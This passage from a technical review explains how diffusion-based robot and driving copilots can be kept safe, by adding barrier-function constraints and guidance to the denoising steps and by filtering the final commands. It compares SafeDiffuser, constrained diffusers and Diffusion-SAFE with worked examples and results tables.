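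A pilot could also make the problem worse by continuing to push toward an obstacle, which holds the machine at the edge of the safe set, where careful demonstrators may never have gone. The pilot may also be unable to tell whether the copilot or the filter changed a command, and so may correct for the wrong one.

None of these experiments combined a human pilot, a learned copilot and a filter, so there is no direct evidence about which effect is stronger. People can work with a filter alone. In *Safety with Agency*, drivers were safer and more satisfied with a filter than without one. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), an operator steered a robot to one switch and then deliberately moved it toward another that it must not touch. There was no accidental contact in 12 attempts. The filter changed 8% of eligible commands in one arrangement of the equipment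 and 27% in another. But neither study tested how a filter affects a learned copilot. The BarrierIK study had a pilot, guidance and a filter, but the guidance was rule-based, so the study could not test whether a filter pushes a copilot into situations outside its training data.

Feedback might help the pilot make the right repair. *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (2026) turns a barrier filter's corrections into forces on the controls, so the pilot can feel which way the filter is pushing. But the pilot keeps full authority over the robot, so the filter can no longer override an unsafe command, and the pilot can push through the force and cause an accident.

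Letting a program make the final decision is dangerous if its information is wrong. Uzun and Yildiz cite the Boeing 737 MAX, on which an automatic system with faulty sensor data repeatedly intervened against the pilots' wishes, with catastrophic results. They also warn of a vicious cycle in systems that adjust their assistance to the pilot's behaviour. Bad assistance changes what the pilot does, and that change may cause the system to continue the bad assistance. A copilot that infers intent from recent commands could enter the same cycle if it misinterpreted the pilot's reactions to the filter as a new goal.

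## Building safety constraints into the denoising steps

A filter that runs after a diffusion copilot can change only the finished output. If the output is a plan with many steps, the filter may fix one part and leave the rest unchanged. Suppose a robot's plan is a straight line of points, 10 centimetres apart, through the centre of a round post with a radius of 30 centimetres. A filter that moves each unsafe point to the nearest safe place pushes half of them to the front of the post and half to the back. Every point is now safe, but two neighbouring points are 60 centimetres apart with the post between them.

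A plan takes shape over many denoising steps, so a program can also correct it while it is still rough and let the model rebuild the rest around the correction. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) demonstrates this with images of bedrooms in which a particular window had to appear at a fixed place. With 200 denoising steps, the model drew a room around the window, with furniture in proportion to it. With 50 steps, the window was still correct, but the rest of the picture was worse.

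### Pushing with a gradient

*Gradient guidance* is the simplest way to influence the steps. The designer defines a safety score for plans, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the program works out which small change to the plan would raise the score fastest. Each reverse step then becomes

next plan = model's usual step + strength · gradient of the score + noise

In *Trajectory Generation, Control, and Safety with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Botteghi, Califano and colleagues (2023) trained a network to classify each moment of a plan as safe or unsafe according to a barrier condition. They used the network's gradient to steer the denoising steps towards safe plans, aiming to avoid solving an optimisation problem before every action. The safety network is separate from the one that generates plans, so only the safety network needs retraining if the robot moves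 to a new room.

Guidance makes safe plans more likely but does not guarantee them. Its push toward safety competes with the model's tendency to reproduce demonstrated behaviour, and nothing checks whether the resulting plan is safe. Guidance strong enough for one plan may be too weak for another, and very strong guidance can produce plans unlike anything in the recordings. A *hard constraint* instead sets a condition that each step must meet, and the program changes the step as much as necessary to meet it.

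### SafeDiffuser

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDiffuser*, turned denoising into a control problem. In an ordinary barrier filter, the robot moves and time runs in seconds. Here the plan itself moves, time counts denoising steps, and the "command" is the change that one step makes to the plan. Let h be the margin of one planned state, such as its distance from an obstacle. At each denoising step, the program does the following:

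1. It runs the model's usual step, including the random noise, and records how the plan changed.
2. For every planned state, it requires that the rate of change of h is at least κ · (target − h), where the target is a small positive margin.
3. It solves a quadratic program for the change closest to the model's that meets all these conditions.
4. It applies that change and goes on to the next step.

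The target margin is above zero because every plan begins as noise, so some of its states usually start inside an obstacle. With a target of zero, their margins would approach zero without ever reaching it. Suppose a planned state starts one metre inside an obstacle and the target is 5 centimetres outside. If each step closes 6% of the remaining gap, the gap after 50 steps is 1.05 × 0.94⁵⁰ = 0.048 metres, so the state ends just outside the obstacle.

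The first version of *SafeDiffuser*, by Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), had no such target in its strict and relaxed methods, and the theorems for those methods guaranteed safety only "with almost probability 1". The 2025 version adds the target and removes that phrase.

#### Local traps

The strict method prevents a planned state from re-entering an obstacle once it has left. If the state leaves early, while the plan is mostly noise, it may leave on the wrong side. Xiao and colleagues call the result a *local trap*, which they define as a planned state exactly on an obstacle's edge and far from the state before it. The broken path through the post has the same defect.

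Xiao and colleagues propose two gentler alternatives to the strict method. The *relaxed* method allows violations at a penalty during the early steps, then phases out this allowance so that the last steps are strict. The *time-varying* method requires h ≥ σ, where σ starts at or below the plan's initial margin and rises to zero. If the obstacle is a post, this is like removing it at the start and letting it grow back to full size. They recommend the strict method only when the forbidden regions have no hollows where a state could get stuck.

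They tested all three in a simulated maze with obstacles that were not in the training data. A negative margin in the table means the worst plan broke the constraint.

| Method | Worst margin, simple constraint | Worst margin, complex constraint | Task score | Time per step | Plans with a trapped state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | −0.98 | −0.89 | 1.60 | 6 ms | not reported |
| Gradient guidance | −0.79 | −0.98 | 0.38 | 53 ms | not reported |
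| Strict, quadratic program | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.52 | 106 ms | 100% |
| Strict, formula | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.54 | 7 ms | 100% |
| Relaxed, formula | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.54 | 7 ms | 36% |
| Time-varying, formula | 0.003 | 0.003 | 1.59 | 7 ms | 48% |

The hard constraints kept every planned state safe and barely lowered the score. Gradient guidance lowered the score by three quarters and was still unsafe. It did better with two simulated walking robots, where it considerably reduced the worst violations but did not eliminate them.

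More than a third of the plans from the relaxed and time-varying methods contained at least one trapped state, and about one in six contained two or more, although the paper's summary lists both methods as free of local traps.

The quadratic program is also slow. For a plan with 256 denoising steps, it raises the computing time from about 1.5 seconds to 27. Xiao and colleagues avoid this by merging constraints or keeping only the two most violated ones, which lets them compute the correction with a formula and brings the total to 1.8 seconds. They still considered diffusion planning itself too slow for real robots.

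### Faster and gentler constraints

*Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control*, presented by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues in 2025, replaces the quadratic program with a multiplier λ, as in the training of residual copilots, but adjusts it while denoising a single plan. Each step pushes the plan away from violations with strength λ. Unlike a fixed guidance strength, λ rises as long as the violation remains. The paper proves that the method reaches a locally best plan that meets the constraint as the number of steps goes to infinity, so a real run, with finitely many steps, can end with a small violation.

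Their constraint also links neighbouring states in the plan. It applies the discrete barrier condition along the robot's path, so each state may use up at most a fixed fraction of the safety margin left at the previous one. Constraining each state separately would allow a plan that goes straight to the edge of the safe region.

In the larger of two mazes, the new methods reduced total violations from 12.4 without constraints to 0.07, or to 0.03 with an added squared penalty. SafeDiffuser had no violations. The new methods took about 3 milliseconds per step, compared with 222 for SafeDiffuser, but Zhang and colleagues ran SafeDiffuser with the quadratic program. Using the formula instead would have narrowed the gap considerably.

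Gadginmath and colleagues change when the corrections happen. They start with a relaxed safe set, large enough to contain the initial noise, and tighten it until it equals the real one at the last step. The plan therefore starts inside the safe set and only has to stay there. The time-varying version of SafeDiffuser rests on a similar idea, but Gadginmath and colleagues also show why early corrections do less harm. They bound the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the corrected outputs drift from the model's usual ones. A correction u made while the model is adding noise of strength g contributes to this bound in proportion to u²/g², so the same correction adds a hundred times as much when the noise is a tenth as strong.

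They tested this on a pretrained policy that pushes a T-shaped block across a table. The constraint limited how jerky each short sequence of movements could be. Over 100 episodes, the policy broke this limit an average of 14 times per episode without the constraint and never with it, while its reward stayed at 0.92. The constraint increased the time to generate each sequence from 47 to 63 milliseconds. It applied only to the movements themselves, and avoiding collisions would also require a model that predicts where the movements lead.

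The method also needs an exact formula for safety. When Gadginmath and colleagues tried neural classifiers as barriers for images, some classifiers labelled unsafe images safe with high confidence, so the filter did nothing.

*MA-SafeDiffuser* (Ravish, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2026) extends SafeDiffuser to several robots. Each robot has its own constraints, and each pair must also keep a minimum distance, so ten robots have 45 pairwise constraints. One computer can correct all the plans together, or each robot can correct its own using predictions of where its neighbours will be. Robots that correct their own plans add a margin proportional to the largest possible prediction error. Two robots that meet head-on might keep giving way to each other indefinitely, so the designer can assign them unequal shares of responsibility for avoiding each other. In tests, the method reduced violations compared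 with unconstrained diffusion planning.

### From a safe plan to a safe machine

The proofs behind these methods concern planned states at the end of denoising. Whether the machine stays safe depends on several further conditions.

#### Random noise

Gadginmath and colleagues cite a proof that corrections based only on the current state can't, in general, keep a noisy system inside a set with probability 1. Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so a rare large value can exceed any margin. If a correction leaves a planned state two standard deviations from the edge, the next noise sample pushes it outside 2.3% of the time.

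A denoising program can avoid this problem, unlike a robot in gusty wind, because it generates the noise itself. It can draw the random number first and then choose a correction that accounts for it. Gadginmath and colleagues do this, and so does the 2025 version of SafeDiffuser. The guarantee then holds for every possible sequence of random numbers, if each correction satisfies the exact condition.

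The corrections satisfy only an approximation of the safety constraint, because the program treats h as linear over each step to keep the problem simple. Suppose a planned state lies against the wall of a round room with a radius of 3 metres, and one step moves it half a metre in a straight line tangent to the wall. Under the linear approximation, its margin is still zero, but the state is now 4 centimetres outside the room. Smaller steps reduce the error. Gadginmath and colleagues saw no violations in their final outputs, but they don't prove a limit on how much these errors can add up.

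#### Carrying out the plan

A planner that outputs states also needs a way to reach them. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to output the action that takes the robot from one planned state to the next. The robot carried out the first action, then made a new plan. The table compares violations in the plans with violations by two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a swimmer.

| Method | Hopper, planned | Hopper, actual | Swimmer, planned | Swimmer, actual |
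|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.55 | 2.61 | 8.38 | 1.12 |
| SafeDiffuser | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Multiplier | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Multiplier with squared penalty | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

SafeDiffuser's plans contained no violations, but the robots that followed them still broke the constraint. With the swimmer, slightly imperfect plans led to much safer behaviour. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the plans staying closer to the demonstrations, where the network that chooses actions is more accurate. Removing the condition linking neighbouring states raised the hopper's actual violations under SafeDiffuser from 0.28 to 1.13.

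A plan can also be impossible to carry out. Suppose the cart is 4 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 4.5 m/s. It needs 5.1 metres to stop, so a crash is certain. If the constraint is only that every planned distance must be zero or more, the program can still produce a "safe" plan, because the motor's limits don't restrict how far it can shift a planned state. An ordinary barrier filter would have no solution here, which would at least reveal the problem. The designer can constrain *d* − *v*²/4 instead of *d*, but the cart must still be able to reach the planned speeds.

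Ravish and colleagues run a second filter on each movement just before the robot makes it, and they call this filter essential. By default, their denoising constraint covers only the start of the plan. Constraining the denoising may leave the final filter with less to correct, but it doesn't remove the need for that filter.

### Diffusion-SAFE

None of these methods had a human pilot. Fan and Kennedy built Diffusion-SAFE for drivers, using two diffusion models. One learned from drivers of varying skill, including their mistakes, and predicts what the current driver will do over the next 3 seconds. The other, the copilot, learned only from clean runs and plans 1.5 seconds ahead. The system works as follows:

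1. The first model generates 15 predictions of the driver's next actions, and a simple car model simulates where each would lead.
2. If more than half of them leave the track or hit an obstacle, a handover begins.
3. The program takes a predicted driver's plan and adds noise to it, with γ = 0.3.
4. The copilot denoises this plan. At each step, the program estimates the finished plan, simulates the car's path and looks up the distance from each point to the nearest track edge or obstacle on a map. It then pushes the plan in the direction that increases the sum of these distances.
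5. The program repeats this with a higher γ each time, until γ = 1 and the copilot has full control.

Step 3 adds noise to a prediction of what the driver will do, so prediction errors also affect how well the copilot preserves the driver's intentions. The process ends in a takeover, whereas an ordinary diffusion copilot keeps correcting the pilot at a fixed γ.

A handover counted as successful if the car stayed on the track and hit nothing until the copilot had full control. The last column gives the average change in the command from one step to the next.

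| Version | Success | Left the track | Hit an obstacle | Change per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 3% | 4% | 0.08 |
| Without the safety push | 84% | 6% | 10% | 0.09 |
| Immediate takeover | 89% | 5% | 6% | 0.52 |
| Blending the two commands | 76% | 8% | 16% | 0.23 |
| Full system, real model car | 87% | 5% | 8% | 0.10 |

Blending did worst, which is consistent with Trautman's argument about averaging two safe choices. The gradual handover was much smoother than an immediate takeover and no less safe.

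Diffusion-SAFE steers plans toward safety but does not guarantee it. The push fades to zero by the last denoising step, the program adds noise after the push, and nothing checks the finished plan. The score is a sum, so large distances from the track's edge at most points can make up for one point off the track. The score also has no threshold, so the push moves even a safe plan toward the middle of the track.

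The short plan can also end just before a crash. Suppose the cart is 5 metres from the wall at 4 m/s and the plan brakes at 1 m/s² for 1.5 seconds. Every planned position is safe, because the cart is 12 centimetres from the wall when the plan ends. But it is still moving at 2.5 m/s, so it is certain to hit the wall.

Fan and Kennedy found that most failures in simulation happened because the handover started too late, when the copilot's short plan could no longer recover the car. On the real car, delays of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds in estimating its position made this worse. The other main failure, which they call *guidance saturation*, occurred when the driver's plan was far off the track and γ was still small, so the few denoising steps could not move the plan back.

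### Starting from a partly noised command

Guidance saturation occurs because partial diffusion has fewer steps in which to make a plan safe. A full run has 50, but a run at γ = 0.2 has only ten. The table shows the effect on both kinds of constraint. For the hard constraint, a planned state again starts one metre inside an obstacle and must end outside it, with a target 5 centimetres beyond the edge. For guidance, the last column shows the strength of Diffusion-SAFE's guidance summed over all the steps, as a share of the total in a full run.

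| γ | Denoising steps | Share of the gap each step must close | First correction | Total guidance strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 6% | 6 cm | 100% |
| 0.4 | 20 | 14% | 15 cm | 16% |
| 0.3 | 15 | 18% | 19 cm | 9% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 26% | 28 cm | 4% |

Partial diffusion skips the noisiest steps, where Fan and Kennedy made the guidance strongest, so the total guidance falls faster than the number of steps. At γ = 0.3, where their handover begins, less than a tenth of the total guidance is left.

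A hard constraint can still make the plan safe in ten steps, or even one, because nothing limits the size of its corrections. But larger corrections leave the model fewer chances to adapt the rest of the plan, and they come when the noise is weak. On the S-shaped noise curve described earlier, the noise variance added per step at γ = 0.4 is about a quarter of its value at the start of a full run, and at γ = 0.2 it is less than 3%. The same push therefore adds about four times as much to Gadginmath and colleagues' bound at γ = 0.4 as at the start of a full run, and nearly forty times as much at γ = 0.2.

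Partial diffusion has an advantage here because it starts from the pilot's plan, which is often nearly safe already, while a full run starts from random noise, which may be far from any safe plan. A plan that clips the corner of an obstacle needs only a small correction, and ten steps may be enough. A badly wrong plan, where the pilot most needs help, is harder to correct when γ is low.

#### One command on the cart

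The cart example involves a single command, so the constraint changes only that command and has no rest of the plan to reorganise. In the earlier example at 5 metres and 4 m/s, a denoiser that keeps 90% of the signal variance turns the pilot's +1 into −1.06 on average, while the barrier filter with κ = 1 allows at most −1.5. If the program limits only the finished sample, it therefore sends exactly −1.5 in 99% of cases.

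If the program splits denoising into two stages, with 95% of the signal variance at the halfway point, the average sample there is −0.08. If it also applies the limit at that point, it changes the sample to −1.5. The second stage processes this value as a slightly noisy demonstration and pulls it toward the demonstrators' average of −1.8, so the average output is −1.70. With three stages, the average output is about −1.73.

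Strict limits at every stage therefore brake harder than the filter requires. The early limit erases most of what remained of the pilot's +1, and the demonstrations determine the rest. However, the early limit also helps the network by moving the noised +1, which was far outside the training data, to within one standard deviation of the average training input.

The strict version can also change commands that were already safe. The filter would pass a pilot command of −1.6 unchanged, but adding the noise raises it above −1.5 nearly half the time. A limit on the noisy sample would then correct an error that only the noise caused.

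A limit that tightens gradually avoids most of this. A limit halfway between the average noised command, +0.95, and the final limit, −1.5, would be −0.28. The second stage turns this into about −1.15, and the final limit changes nearly every output to −1.5. For a single command, the gradual version therefore gives almost the same result as a filter at the end but takes more computation. The extra computation can be worthwhile for a copilot that plans many steps ahead, where changing one part of the plan should change the others.

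At γ = 0 there are no denoising steps to constrain, so even a dangerous command reaches the machine unchanged. If the pilot or the program can set γ to 0, the copilot still needs a separate filter on the final command.
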